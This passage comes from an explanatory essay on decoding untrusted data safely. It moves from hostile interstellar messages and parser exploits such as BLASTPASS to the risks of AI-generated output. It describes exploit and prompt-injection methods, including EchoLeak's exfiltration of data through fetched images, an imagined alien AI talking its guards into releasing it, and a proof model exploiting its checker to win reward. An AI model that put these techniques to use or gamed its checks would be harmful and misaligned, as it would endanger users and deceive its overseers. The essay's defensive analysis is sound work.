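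Bryan Ford's *VXA* applied the idea to archives, so that people could still open compressed files after the original software had disappeared. Each archive contains its own decoders, which run in a virtual machine and can only read the compressed data and write the result. Ford argues that if the virtual machine is correct, the worst a hostile decoder can do is garble its own output.

That condition is hard to meet. Wireshark, a program for examining network traffic, includes its own version of SigComp's machine. Red Hat's *CVE-2010-2995* describes a counting error in this version that caused a buffer overflow and might have let an attacker run code. Launchpad's *CVE 2010-2286* describes another flaw that let an attacker trap the machine in an infinite loop, which the standard's limit on steps should prevent. Wireshark's *SigComp UDVM buffer overflow* (2014) describes a third flaw, fixed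 that year, that made the program read past the end of a buffer.

Newer designs have had similar trouble. In *AnyBlox*, Gienieczko, Kuschewski and colleagues (2025) propose bundling databases with decoders written in WebAssembly, a language that browsers use to run programs from websites. They rejected an alternative that checks each decoder before running it, partly because the existing checker had bugs and let unsafe programs through. WebAssembly's design is mathematically verified, but they note that this protects a computer only if the software that runs it implements the design correctly.

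### Specifications that invite errors

The sender can't write the interpreter, but it can influence the mistakes programmers make when they write it. A specification, the document that describes a format, always leaves some decisions to programmers. The ten-instruction format doesn't define what Copy does when the message has no numbers left, or what happens if an End loop has no matching Begin loop. An interpreter that searched backward for the missing Begin loop could run past the start of the program into other memory.

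Similarly, the Dolby format set no limit on the size field that Project Zero exploited. Project Zero remarks that people experienced in finding such flaws might see the problem from the specification alone. There is no sign that Dolby left out the limit on purpose, but a hostile sender could do so.

The sender could probably get us to write a flawed decoder without knowing our programming languages or processors. Every computer has finite memory, so programmers have to decide how much room to give each number. McConnell's examples of addition involve only small numbers, so they fit both ordinary addition and addition on an 8-bit counter, where 200 + 100 = 44. Programmers who had seen only these examples might choose a counter that was too small, and the decoder would work correctly until the sender transmitted a large number, which could be months later.

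Other features of a format could also cause trouble on almost any computer:

| Feature of the format | Mistake it invites |
|---|---|
| The same length appears in two places | The decoder reserves memory using one length and copies data using the other |
| Brackets can be nested to any depth | The decoder uses more memory for each level until it runs out |
| One part of the message refers to another by its position | The decoder follows a reference to a position outside the message |
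| A rule applies only in very rare cases | Programmers never test it, because no ordinary message uses it |

People who write specifications can predict some of these mistakes. Surtees and West also published *SigComp Torture Tests* (2006), a set of programs that check how an implementation handles boundary cases and errors that well-behaved compression methods rarely produce. They wanted to help programmers avoid mistakes, but a hostile sender could use similar knowledge to cause them. The sender would be at a disadvantage, though, because Surtees and West knew how human programmers work.

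Haste in writing decoders would help the sender. Garrett expects governments and companies to compete to decode a message that seems valuable, and warns that such a race would reward speed over rigor. The 2026 version of the principles for SETI researchers encourages them to publish the code behind a detection. If they published their decoders too, thousands of people might run the same hurried program. Other programmers could then find its mistakes, but possibly not before many people had used it.

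Even so, causing a mistake is much easier than exploiting it. In Python, whole numbers grow as needed, so 200 + 100 is always 300. Writing past the end of a buffer could overwrite a return address in C, but Rust normally stops the program first. The sender can't know which language the programmers will choose, and separate teams would probably make different mistakes.

A specification that guaranteed a usable flaw in the decoder would help the sender only a little. If one decoder in 100 would otherwise have such a flaw, the guarantee would reduce the previous section's count of unknown bits by about 7. In Leech's example, the sender would still have to guess 57 bits for the memory layout and the address, as well as the payload. A hostile specification for a format that only stores pictures could therefore make many decoders crash, but it would be very unlikely to take control of one.

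### A flaw in a decoder that runs programs

The sender is much better off if the format can also compute. Suppose a programmer forgets the rule about the edges of the grid. When the pen moves left from the first cell, it enters whatever memory comes before the grid, where Add, Subtract and the loops still work. The sender's program can then examine the computer it is running on.

This removes the main obstacle to adaptive search from another star, the long wait for each reply. A program already running on the computer could make millions of observations per second.

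The sender defined the ten instructions and could build their meanings into the program. The computer's memory also contains a translation of all ten into the processor's own language. A sufficiently capable program that could read this translation might use it to decipher part of the processor's instruction set, much as scholars used the Greek text on the Rosetta Stone to decipher Egyptian writing. It could also look for the variable that stores the pen's position, since it could calculate the expected value. In principle, it could discover on arrival much of what NSO had to study in advance.

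No experiment has shown that a program can do this on a computer whose design its author did not know. A single attempt to read memory the operating system has not made available would normally crash the interpreter. The program would also have to work out how to use the operating system, and get past any sandbox, before it could send or save anything. A small decompressor could not plausibly manage this. A very large program might, especially if it were an artificial intelligence, which McConnell thinks a message could contain. McConnell advises caution about where such a program is run, because people might not understand how it works.

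An alien AI might escape without exploiting a software flaw. In Hippke and Learned's main scenario, a government runs one on an isolated computer on the Moon, with bombs ready to destroy it. The AI offers its guards a cure for cancer in exchange for a little more computing power, or promises to save a guard's dying daughter. Hippke and Learned argue that someone would eventually let it out. This is a serious objection to talking to such a program, but not to running a decoder that produces one picture and stops.

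*Message decontamination is impossible* concludes that nobody could make a complex message safe with certainty. But it describes the risk as very small and the possible benefits as very large, and it does "strongly encourage" people to read any message that arrives. Garrett also prefers careful handling to leaving a message unread.

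## Ways to decode untrusted data more safely

Anyone who decided to read such a message could use techniques that engineers already rely on for files from strangers. Some keep a decoder from making a mistake, and others limit the damage when it makes one. The toy decoder that reserves 44 bytes for a 300-byte picture shows where each of them acts:

| Defense | What happens to the hostile picture |
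|---|---|
| A format with fixed sizes | The file can't state any sizes, so the decoder has nothing to add up |
| Checks before processing | The decoder rejects the file because 300 bytes is over its limit |
| A memory-safe language | The program stops when it tries to write byte 45 |
| Memory checks in hardware | The processor stops the program at byte 49 |
| A sandbox | The attacker takes over the decoder but can reach little else |
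| Conversion to a plain bitmap | The attacker takes over the decoder, but everyone else receives only a grid of colors |

### Simple formats and strict checks

If every field in a format has a fixed size, the decoder never has to do arithmetic with a length chosen by the sender. A picture of exactly 1,000 by 1,000 points, with one byte for each, is always a million bytes long, so the decoder can reject a file of any other length before reading any points. Such files are large and inflexible, so few popular formats work this way. The LangSec advice hosted by Dartmouth is less strict. It recommends regular or context-free languages, because software can generate recognizers for them, and those recognizers are the easiest to get right.

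Even simple formats pick up extra features. BMP, an old Windows picture format, is little more than a header and a list of pixels. But in 2019 Chrome's BMP decoder began to open JPEG and PNG pictures embedded in BMP files, which exposed two much more complicated decoders. According to *Intent to deprecate and remove* (Anforowicz, 2025), the main reason for adding this was to handle every file in a set of test pictures. Firefox and Safari never supported the feature, and Chrome's usage data showed nobody using it. Chrome's developers have since removed it.

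Decoders for complicated formats need to check data strictly before acting on it. BLASTPASS worked because the WebP decoder built its tables before checking the code lengths. That check only requires addition. A code *L* bits long uses up 1/2ᴸ of the available codes, so the fractions for a complete set must add up to 1. Lengths of 1, 2 and 2 are valid because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1, but lengths of 1, 1 and 2 give 1.25, which is more codes than exist. A decoder that did this addition first would have rejected NSO's picture before any damage occurred.

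Google Project Zero also found that the Wallet pass containing the picture lacked several required files. Apple's ordinary software for displaying passes rejected it, but the supposedly secure version inside BlastDoor tried to display it. Ian Beer also recommends limiting the size of the camera notes that NSO used to arrange the phone's memory, or rejecting notes with duplicate entries, which NSO's had.

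Strict checks can reject malformed files that people still want to open. They also don't help if the decoder later mishandles a valid file.

### Memory-safe languages

A memory-safe language makes the checks that C and C++ leave to the programmer. In a Rust version of the toy decoder, the total would still wrap around to 44 under the usual release settings. The program would stop rather than write past the buffer, though an attacker could still use this to crash it.

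Android provides the best measurements. Its memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that in 2025 they made up less than 20 percent of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time, compared with an industry norm of about 70 percent. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical figure of about 1,000 per million for its C and C++ code.

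One flaw is a very small sample. If flaws occur independently, finding one is compatible with an expected number as high as 5.6, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That would be 1.1 flaws per million lines, still about 900 times fewer than in C and C++. A bigger problem is that the Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws. The thousandfold difference may therefore be exaggerated, but only a huge error would change the conclusion.

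The one flaw was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, an image decoder. The mistake was in a block of Rust code marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things that the compiler can't check. About 4 percent of Android's Rust code is in such blocks. Google fixed the flaw before release. Even without the fix, attackers could not have exploited it on phones with Android's standard memory manager, which leaves an inaccessible gap after large buffers, so the overflow could only have caused a crash.

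Rust's standard library also depends on unsafe code. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, November 2026) reported that a Microsoft team had used an AI system to find several memory-safety flaws there. Programmers could trigger some of them without writing unsafe code themselves. In one recurring pattern, the library relied on user-supplied code to behave correctly.

Replacing old decoders takes time. *C++ отправляют на заслуженный отдых* (Antipov, 2026) describes how Chrome's developers are replacing theirs with Rust versions, one format at a time. They began with PNG, then replaced the BMP decoder in about six months. The new BMP decoder decodes pictures in 20 to 50 percent less time, which the developers attribute to simpler libraries and the removal of old code, not to Rust itself. WebP and TIFF, the two formats in BLASTPASS, are planned for later.

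AI can speed up this work. Google's security team used it to translate giflib, a C library for reading GIFs, into Rust. The team tested the result with differential fuzzing, giving both versions the same altered files and looking for differences in how they handled them. The new library was about as fast as the old one, but InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) notes that such translations still need human oversight.

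New formats are easier to secure because developers can insist on a safe decoder from the start. Before Mozilla added the JPEG XL picture format to Firefox, it challenged the format's team at Google to write a decoder in Rust, and Firefox now uses that decoder, according to CyberInsider. Astronomers could also require a safe decoder for any format described in a message.

They could also use a more restrictive language than Rust. Chrome decodes GIFs with code written in Wuffs, a language that Google engineers designed for handling untrusted files. The Wuffs compiler only builds a program if it can prove that no sum will wrap around and no access will fall outside a buffer, so it would reject the toy decoder. Wuffs code also cannot open files or use the network.

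### Parsers with machine-checked proofs

EverParse, a tool from Microsoft Research, produces parsers together with mathematical proofs that they have certain properties. An engineer writes a precise description of a format, including the size of each field and any conditions on its value. EverParse turns the description into a parser in C, and proof-checking software checks the proofs.

The proof shows that the parser never reads outside its input, that none of its calculations wrap around, and that it accepts exactly the inputs that fit the description. It also shows that the parser reads each byte at most once, so another program can't change the data between the check and its use. Microsoft reported in 2022 that it had replaced handwritten parsers for nearly 100 kinds of message in Hyper-V, its software for running virtual computers, with ones proved this way.

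The proof assumes that the description, the proof software, the C compiler and the processor are all correct. It also covers only the parser. Suppose an engineer's description of the toy format lets the color table and the pixels each take up to 255 bytes. The verified parser would correctly accept sizes of 200 and 100. If a handwritten decoder then added them with an 8-bit counter, the counter would overflow as before. Preventing this would require a proof about the whole decoder, which is much harder for something like video.

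If the sender described the format in the message itself, a proof about the parser would show that the parser followed the sender's rules without corrupting memory. It would not show that the rules were complete or that carrying them out was harmless.

### Memory checks in hardware

In 2025 Apple introduced Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), which catches many memory errors as they happen. Apple builds it into A19 and M5 processors and their successors. MIE relies on memory tagging. The memory manager gives each block of memory a small number, called a tag, and puts the same tag in the address the program uses for the block. The processor compares the two tags on each access and stops the program if they differ.

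Suppose the toy decoder's buffer is in the heap. The processor keeps one tag for every 16 bytes, so a 44-byte buffer takes up 48. The processor allows the overflow through byte 48, then stops it at byte 49 if the next block has a different tag. There are 16 possible tags, so an attacker who forges an address without knowing the right tag has to guess about four extra bits. MIE also includes measures to keep attackers from learning the tags.

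Tagging doesn't stop an overflow from one part of a memory block into another, or attacks that don't corrupt memory, such as FORCEDENTRY's escape from its sandbox. Older devices don't have tagging and still depend on software fixes. In October 2026 Apple had to extend its fix for the font flaw to older iPhones and iPads (The Hacker News, *Apple Backports Fix for Exploited CoreGraphics Flaw to Older iPhones and iPads*, 2026).

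Apple's own research found that MIE disrupts every public exploit chain against recent versions of iOS, according to Calif. But the people who built those exploits were not trying to get around MIE, so the finding is little evidence of how well it stops attackers who are. iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* reports that researchers have since got past the protection.

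On November 3, 2026, Calif also showed a video of an attack on an iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode. This setting disables many features to protect people at high risk, such as journalists and politicians. *Blockierungsmodus geknackt* (Rechsteiner, 2026) describes how the attack began with a PDF sent over AirDrop, Apple's file-sharing system for nearby devices, and survived an update to iOS 27.2. The video shows that such an attack is possible, but not how reliable it is or how much work it took.

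### BlastDoor as a test of sandboxing

Apple added BlastDoor to iPhones in 2020, moving most parsing of incoming messages into a separate process with few permissions. That process was written largely in Swift, a mostly memory-safe language. Two NSO attacks later tested the design.

FORCEDENTRY avoided BlastDoor because the step that made GIFs loop ran outside it. Apple moved all GIF decoding into BlastDoor in iOS 15. About a month later, in an iOS 14 update, it reduced the number of image formats that the looping step would accept, according to Beer and Groß.

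BLASTPASS took over a process inside BlastDoor. Swift didn't prevent this, because the flaw was in a WebP library written in C. NSO then needed to escape the sandbox, which still allowed access to several system services and to the graphics drivers, any of which might have had a flaw. NSO presumably found a way out, since Citizen Lab reported that the attack could compromise fully updated iPhones, but the method remains unknown.

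Attackers could also reach the WebP decoder from outside the sandbox. Beer later received crash logs from November 2023, two months after Apple fixed the flaw. Two of them strongly suggest that attackers had tried to reach the decoder through the Messages app itself, where BlastDoor offered no protection.

Beer concludes that sandboxes of this kind make an attack longer but "don't necessarily reduce the size of the initial remote attack surface". He would prioritize finding out exactly what code a stranger's message can reach, and then reducing that code. The two attacks support his view. Apple isolated the GIF step after FORCEDENTRY, but two years later a stranger could still reach the WebP and TIFF decoders by sending a Wallet pass.

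A longer attack is still harder to build. BlastDoor forced NSO to find and protect a second exploit, and a distant sender would have to prepare that one blind as well. Beer also suggests loading Apple's shared code at different addresses in BlastDoor than in other processes. He suspects that NSO learned the addresses through HomeKit. If so, this change would have made those addresses useless against BlastDoor.

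Chrome's developers combine sandboxes with safer languages through their Rule of 2. Code may do at most two of three dangerous things: handle untrusted input, use a memory-unsafe language, or run with high privileges. A C++ image decoder already does the first two, so it must run in a sandbox. The design that BLASTPASS attacked satisfied this rule, which supports Beer's view that isolation alone is not enough.

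### One-way links and plain bitmaps

A one-way data link, or data diode, enforces isolation physically. A typical one is an optical fiber with a light source at one end and only a detector at the other. If the decoding computer is at the detector end, even an attacker who fully controls it can't send anything back through the fiber. This rules out adaptive search over the link, but it doesn't protect the decoding computer from the data it receives. The computer also can't request damaged data again, so the sender must transmit everything several times or add error correction.

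The safest way to pass decoded results out of a sandbox for people to view is as a plain bitmap, an uncompressed grid of colors. Dangerzone, a free program maintained by the Freedom of the Press Foundation, does this for journalists who receive documents from strangers. It opens a document in a sandbox, turns every page into pixels and builds a new PDF from the pixels alone.

If the bitmap always has 1,000 by 1,000 points, with three bytes for each point's color, it is exactly 3,000,000 bytes long. Every sequence of that length is a valid picture, so the program that displays it doesn't have to parse any structure or handle invalid input. The conversion loses sound, links and searchable text. An attacker who takes over the converter can also choose what the picture shows, for example by changing the account number on an invoice.

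The case for both methods rests on how they work, since there are no statistics for them like Android's.

### Handling a signal in stages

No scanner can reliably recognize everything harmful in a format that allows programs, which limits Carrigan's proposal to decontaminate signals. It is more practical to limit what the sender controls, and to loosen those limits only after simpler methods stop producing results.

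Astronomers would first store the raw samples in fixed-size blocks, with headers that the observatory writes. One of Breakthrough Listen's channels, about 3 million hertz wide, produces roughly 12 megabytes per second, or a terabyte per day. The only drawback for the science is the storage required, because the recording keeps everything the receiver measured in that channel. The remaining risk comes mostly from people who might forge or alter copies. The observatory can publish a cryptographic hash of each file, a short number calculated from its contents, so anyone can check whether a copy is genuine.

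The next program should turn samples into bits and do nothing else. Suppose the signal switches between two tones, and each symbol lasts 1,000 samples. The program reads 1,000 samples, compares the power of the two tones, writes a 0 or a 1 and moves on. A billion samples always give a million bits, whatever the signal contains, and the program never uses a number from the signal as a length or an address. Several teams could write this program independently and compare their output.

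A simple demodulator like this is slow to use because engineers have to find the tones and timing themselves. If the sender changes its method partway through, the rest of the output will be nonsense until the engineers adjust the program, but they can always start again from the raw samples. A mistake in the program might produce wrong bits or a crash, but it would give the sender almost nothing to exploit.

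People can then look at the bits as a grid of black and white points. The practice message of 7 × 359 × 757 bits that Hippke and Learned describe would be easy to read this way, because only six widths fill a rectangle exactly, apart from a single row or column: 7, 359, 757, 2,513, 5,299 and 271,763. Someone could try all six in a few minutes and would see the pictures at a width of 359 or 757.

The danger at this stage is that other software might open the bits by accident. If they are packed eight to a byte, as is usual, a program that guesses file types could mistake the result for a picture or a document. The attacks on Samsung phones worked because a service scanned stored pictures automatically. Storing each bit as a whole byte, 0 for black and 255 for white, takes eight times the space but largely solves the problem, because almost no common format begins with only those two values.

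A grid reveals uncompressed pictures and repeated patterns, but compressed data will look like noise. Much of a sophisticated message might therefore stay unreadable at this stage, which is the main scientific drawback. The software risk is very small, but a picture could still mislead people, or they could build something dangerous from a diagram.

Programmers would write richer decoders only after that, based on whatever the message explains about its own format. They should use a restricted language such as Wuffs and strictly limit the decoder's memory and number of steps. The decoder should run on a computer with no network or radio connection that receives the bits through a one-way link and outputs only fixed-size bitmaps. Operators should restore the computer to a known state after every run so that nothing a message changes can persist.

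This would make research much slower. Few people could work on the message at once, and a large simulation or an interactive program would be hard to study through still pictures. Some risk would remain, because the compiler, operating system and processor could all have flaws. If the format can run programs, the sender's code could search for those flaws after it arrives.

These precautions also don't prevent persuasion, because a bitmap can contain writing. The AI that Hippke and Learned imagine could still offer its guards a cure for cancer. Garrett told Cooper that people might study a download in quarantine, but with a very advanced sender there "would probably always be a risk of external connections being made". Quarantine therefore suits a decoder that produces a picture and stops much better than it suits a program that converses with people.

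### What the SETI principles say

SETI's new rules for handling a detection say little about hostile content. In June 2026 the International Academy of Astronautics (2026) announced that it had ratified the first major revision of the rules in over 15 years. The final *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (International Academy of Astronautics, 2026) calls for "best practices for the safe, reliable, and resilient handling of data" and asks researchers to protect evidence with "tamper-proof records, and precautionary protocols".

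The declaration does not define these practices or protocols. The surrounding text is about preventing data loss or alteration, including by keeping copies in at least two places. In January 2026 Garrett, who led the revision, told Cooper that the draft did not expressly address the danger of a harmful message, though its rules on storing data would indirectly reduce it. His comment still applies because the data-handling clause is the same as in the September 2025 draft, published in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025).

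Other clauses in the principles make a quarantine harder. Once researchers have confirmed a detection, they should publish the underlying data and "any detected information content", and share their analysis code. Other scientists need the data to check the discovery, and no single government should be able to keep a message to itself. But publication would let anyone open the message with any software. The principles are also voluntary, so they would not bind a government or an amateur who found a signal first.

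Astronomers could still influence what most people do by making the safe way to read a message the easiest one. They could publish the raw samples with the black-and-white grids and, later, a carefully checked decoder. The academy plans to add best-practice guidelines, which could include such a procedure, and to set up a permanent subcommittee to advise after a detection. It lists the subcommittee's fields of expertise as science, ethics, law, social sciences and communications, but doesn't specifically mention computer security.

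## Data produced by AI systems more capable than their users

A distant sender's ignorance protects us better than any of these defenses, but it doesn't protect us from AI systems. The human writing and code used to train a language model contain much of what an alien would have to guess, and the model may also get feedback on its earlier attempts.

An AI system that can run commands or use the internet can do harm without exploiting a parser. The comparison with a radio message applies to output that people only read, display, load or check, such as a chat answer, a file of numbers or a mathematical proof. People now accept some output of this kind that they cannot go through themselves. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for the Lean proof checker is 13 million lines long, according to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026).

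### How an AI sender differs from an alien one

Nearly all the difficulty in Leech's calculation came from not knowing the receiving computer's instruction set, and an AI system knows the common ones. The system may not know which version of a program will open its output, and address randomization hides the program's current memory addresses. But FORCEDENTRY and the Samsung pictures showed that a file can be built to work out these addresses without outside help if its author has studied the decoder.

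| What an attacker needs | A distant sender | An AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction set and common libraries | Has to guess them | Learned them in training |
| A flaw in the decoder | Has to guess one | Knows many published flaws and can look for new ones in the source code |
| Current information | Out of date by at least two years for each light-year of distance | Usually out of date by months or a few years, or current if it can search the web |
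| A copy to test on | Unavailable | Available if people let it run programs |
| The result of each attempt | Takes years to arrive, if anyone replies | Takes seconds if a user or program reports it |

*Calif MIE, Part I* describes what a model can do when it has a copy of its target and feedback on its attempts. An agent running the Kimi K3 model spent five days attacking a virtual Mac. It worked out how a parser in the system worked and gained the ability to write a number of its choice into protected memory, though it did not get full control. Its human supervisor made no technical choices, but told it when it had reached a dead end and suggested that it look at the crash logs.

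Developers can also give a model feedback without meaning to. They often train models by passing the output to an automatic checker and rewarding whatever the checker accepts. Each result provides one bit of information, like each crash in Bittau and colleagues' attacks on servers, and training then makes the accepted kinds of output more likely. If the checker has a flaw, training can find it even if nobody is looking for it.

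### Model files

A trained AI model consists mostly of large tables of numbers, called weights. An AI system that trains or modifies another model might hand over a file of these weights. Loading some kinds of file runs a program the sender wrote.

Python programs have often saved models as pickles. A pickle contains instructions for a small virtual machine that rebuilds the saved object. One of these instructions can call almost any function on the computer, including one that starts other programs. This is part of the format's design, so an attacker doesn't need a vulnerability. Python's documentation warns people to open only pickles they trust.

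PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models, added a restricted mode for loading them that was supposed to accept only simple kinds of data, such as lists, dictionaries and tables of numbers (BeyondMachines, *Critical remote code execution flaw reported in PyTorch Framework*). In 2025 Ji'an Zhou showed that a file loaded in this mode could still run commands. Zhou's advisory, reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*, notes that PyTorch's documentation had described the mode as safe. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and lists every version before 2.6.0 as affected.

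The safetensors format, from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, removes the instructions altogether. The file begins with the length of a text header, followed by the header, which gives each table's name, number type, dimensions and position. The rest of the file is the numbers. A loader can check with simple arithmetic that each table takes up the right number of bytes.

A file format that contains no executable instructions still needs a correct parser. GGUF, a popular format for running models on ordinary computers, also stores tables and a description of them. In 2024, researchers at the software company Databricks reported that a common GGUF loader multiplied a count from the file by the size of each record without checking that the result would fit. A huge count could make the loader reserve too little memory, the same mistake the toy decoder made with addition. A critical flaw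 listed in 2026 as CVE-2026-7482 let model files make a program read past the end of a buffer and leak the data it found there.

The safest arrangement is for the AI system to supply only the numbers and for the user's own software to set the dimensions and write the header. The AI system then has about as little control over the file's structure as a transmitter in space has over the format of an observatory's recordings.

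### Chat windows and terminals

Plain text needs very little decoding, but few programs display only plain text. A chat window may turn a model's answer into headings, tables, formulas, diagrams and pictures, and each of these features adds a decoder to the attack surface.

Pictures cause an additional problem when the answer includes a picture's web address and the window automatically fetches the picture. The request includes that address, so if the model has seen a four-digit code and writes an address ending in those digits, the server's owner can read the code in the server's log. This works even if the window has no memory flaw. Automatic fetching also breaks the isolation of a reader that was supposed only to receive data.

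Terminals, the text windows that programmers use to give commands, act on control codes within the text they display. These codes change colors, move the cursor and erase lines, so the text on the screen can differ from the text in the file. On some older terminals, codes could also set the window's title and then enter that title as though the user had typed it, as the security researcher H. D. Moore described in 2003. Terminal developers have mostly disabled this feature. A program can avoid both problems by removing all control codes except tabs and line breaks before displaying a model's output.

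### Proof checkers

Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. Most of Lean is a large program that translates what people write into elementary logical steps. A much smaller program, the kernel, checks those steps. Anyone who trusts the kernel can accept a proof without reading it or trusting its author. In LangSec's terms, the kernel is a recognizer that should accept only valid proofs.

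A soundness bug is a flaw that lets a false statement through. An attacker who gets a single contradiction past the kernel can use it to "prove" any statement. Suppose the kernel accepts both A and not-A. Since it accepts A, it must also accept "A or B" for any statement B. But not-A rules out A, so the kernel must accept B.

Lean source files can define new notation and run arbitrary code while Lean translates them. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* warns that this code can redefine what a theorem is, or write to the disk. To guard against this, Lean users have Comparator, a tool that processes an untrusted proof in a sandbox and exports the resulting statements and logical steps as text. It compares them with a statement the user trusts, without loading the compiled files that came with the proof.

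The text format stops some attacks. *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, January 2026) used code in a source file to make a negative number look like a natural number in memory. Lean then accepted that this number was neither greater than a certain large number nor less than or equal to it, which is a contradiction. The exploit passed the checking tool SafeVerify but not Comparator, presumably because a number written out as digits can't be disguised this way.

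Lean's developers acknowledge that other soundness bugs survive the export. On July 25, 2026, an apparent Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture appeared. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. According to Openwall, the kernel accepted the proof, and it took three days for someone to trace the trick. Ramana Kumar had knowingly used a real soundness bug he had found, as a joke to help launch his company, which uses a different checker that he co-wrote.

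The kernel had skipped part of a definition because that part disappeared when the kernel simplified the definition. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* describes this as a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. An attacker could trigger the bug only by sending the definition straight to the kernel, since Lean's ordinary translation step would have rejected it.

In August OpenAI reported that it had used its internal models to find three more ways to prove a falsehood. One was a memory corruption flaw. Lean counts the references to each object and releases the object's memory when the count reaches zero. The counter had 32 bits. Lean (2026) warned that on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a proof could make the count overflow, so that Lean released memory it was still using. An attacker could use this to prove a false statement. The 18-gigabyte figure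 probably reflects the size of the references. If the counter goes wrong after 2³¹ references and each takes 8 bytes, they fill about 17 gigabytes.

The other two were mistakes in the kernel's logic. One involved the test for whether two expressions are equal, which sometimes fails even when they are. It might confirm that A equals B and B equals C, but not that A equals C. The kernel grouped expressions that had passed the test, so after the first two tests it would treat A and C as equal. The result depended on the order of the tests, and an OpenAI agent wrote two exploits that used this.

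### Using more than one checker

Programmers have written several independent kernels for Lean. Lean (2026) lists nanoda, written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean itself, among others, and the project runs a public site for comparing them. Their record against the 2026 bugs is mixed:

| Flaw in the official kernel | Effect on independent kernels |
|---|---|
| The skipped part of a definition | nanoda did not have this flaw, but the Collatz proof also exploited an unrelated one in an older version of nanoda |
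| The saved equality tests | nanoda rejected both exploits |
| A test for whether an expression is a proposition | nanoda accepted the false proof; Lean's developers believe lean4lean would not |
| The reference counter | nanoda and other kernels that do not use Lean's memory system were safe |

The details of the Collatz case come from Lean (2026), whose developers urged people checking malicious proofs to update nanoda as well. The case implies that kernels' failures may not be independent when someone is attacking them. Suppose two kernels each wrongly accept one ordinary mistake in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will accept the same mistake only once in a million times. But an attacker with the source code can look for a flaw in each kernel and put both exploits in one proof. A second kernel then adds the work of finding another flaw, but the user can no longer multiply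 the two error rates. Extra kernels are still worth using, though they protect much better against accidents than against a capable attacker.

Such flaws matter little to people who check only their own work. According to the release notes for Lean 4.34.0 (Lean, 2026), all three of OpenAI's exploits required a deliberately constructed input. The notes also describe new checks, including a 128-megabyte limit on the numbers the kernel will calculate. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 kernel type checking bypass via mismatched structure projections* classes another kernel flaw as type confusion, in which a program treats one kind of data as another. Attackers have long used such flaws against browsers.

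Trail of Bits found a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that needed no kernel flaw. It used a Lean function that extracts part of a text. For a request for one byte at an enormous position, the function's mathematical definition returned an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original. Lean can optionally accept a compiled program's result as a step in a proof, so it accepted both answers and hence a contradiction. LangSec researchers warn about this kind of disagreement between two interpretations of the same input. A careful user would have noticed the problem, because a standard command that lists a proof's assumptions showed that this one relied on the compiler.

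*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* records a $256 bet between its two authors, Max and Thomas, on whether an AI-generated proof will fool experts. Max wins if, within a year, a flawed proof passes Comparator and survives at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean programmers. Thomas expects AI systems to find more soundness bugs, but thinks the exported text lets people safely examine a suspicious proof from many angles. The Collatz proof supports Thomas's view so far, since reviewers, including AI models, could find the trick once they looked.

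### When the reader is another language model

People also use language models to summarize, grade and monitor text. A language model receives both its instructions and the text it is working on as words, and it can mistake one for the other. Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Science Report 5*, define a prompt injection as hidden instructions in content that a model has to process. They put such instructions in papers and asked models to grade them. Older and smaller models such as GPT-4o mini raised the grades they gave by nearly 20 percentage points on average. Newer models resisted better but almost never mentioned noticing anything, so a user would rarely have learned of the attempt.

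In June 2025, the security research group Aim Labs published EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. The attack combined a prompt injection with an automatically fetched picture. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions worded as if for a human reader. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, it retrieved the email along with confidential material. The instructions led the model to put some of that material in a picture's address, and the chat window sent the material out when it fetched the picture. The employee did not have to open the email. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected.

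Prompt injection resembles the earliest buffer overflow attacks, because both exploit a system that keeps instructions and data in the same place. The knowledge they require is very different:

| | Parser exploit | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker has to know | The program's code and often its memory layout | A language the model understands, and roughly what people use the model for |
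| Effect of a small error in the input | The exploit usually fails | Usually none, since many wordings work |
| Use against a different target | Usually needs new details | Often works unchanged, though less reliably |
| What the attacker gains | Control of the program | Influence over the model's output, and over any actions it can take |

An AI system already knows human languages, so it can write a prompt injection, which a distant civilization could do only after learning one. Address randomization and stack cookies don't help, since the attack uses no addresses. It is also hard to say exactly what has gone wrong, because Dullien's theory begins with a precise description of the machine the programmer intended, and nobody has one for a language model. Developers instead train models to give less authority to text from outside sources. Under OpenAI's published rules, for instance, its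 models should not treat search results as instructions. No processor enforces such a rule, so the model may still break it.

The risk grows as people let models read more. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who studied prompt injection through a large public competition, note that models increasingly process emails, documents and code from outside sources in situations where mistakes can do serious harm.

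### What AI systems have done without being asked

No AI system is publicly known to have taken control of a computer by putting an exploit, unprompted, in passive output that the computer read. There are documented cases of AI output that exploited a flaw in the reader to win undeserved approval.

The clearest example involves DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to write Lean proofs. In each round of training, the model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 problems, or 8,192 in all. Each proof earned a reward of 1 if DeepSeek's checking program accepted it and 0 if not. In April 2025, Jiang started a discussion of the results among Lean users (*DeepSeek-Prover V2*, 2025). The next day, one user noticed that two of the published proofs did not seem to prove anything difficult.

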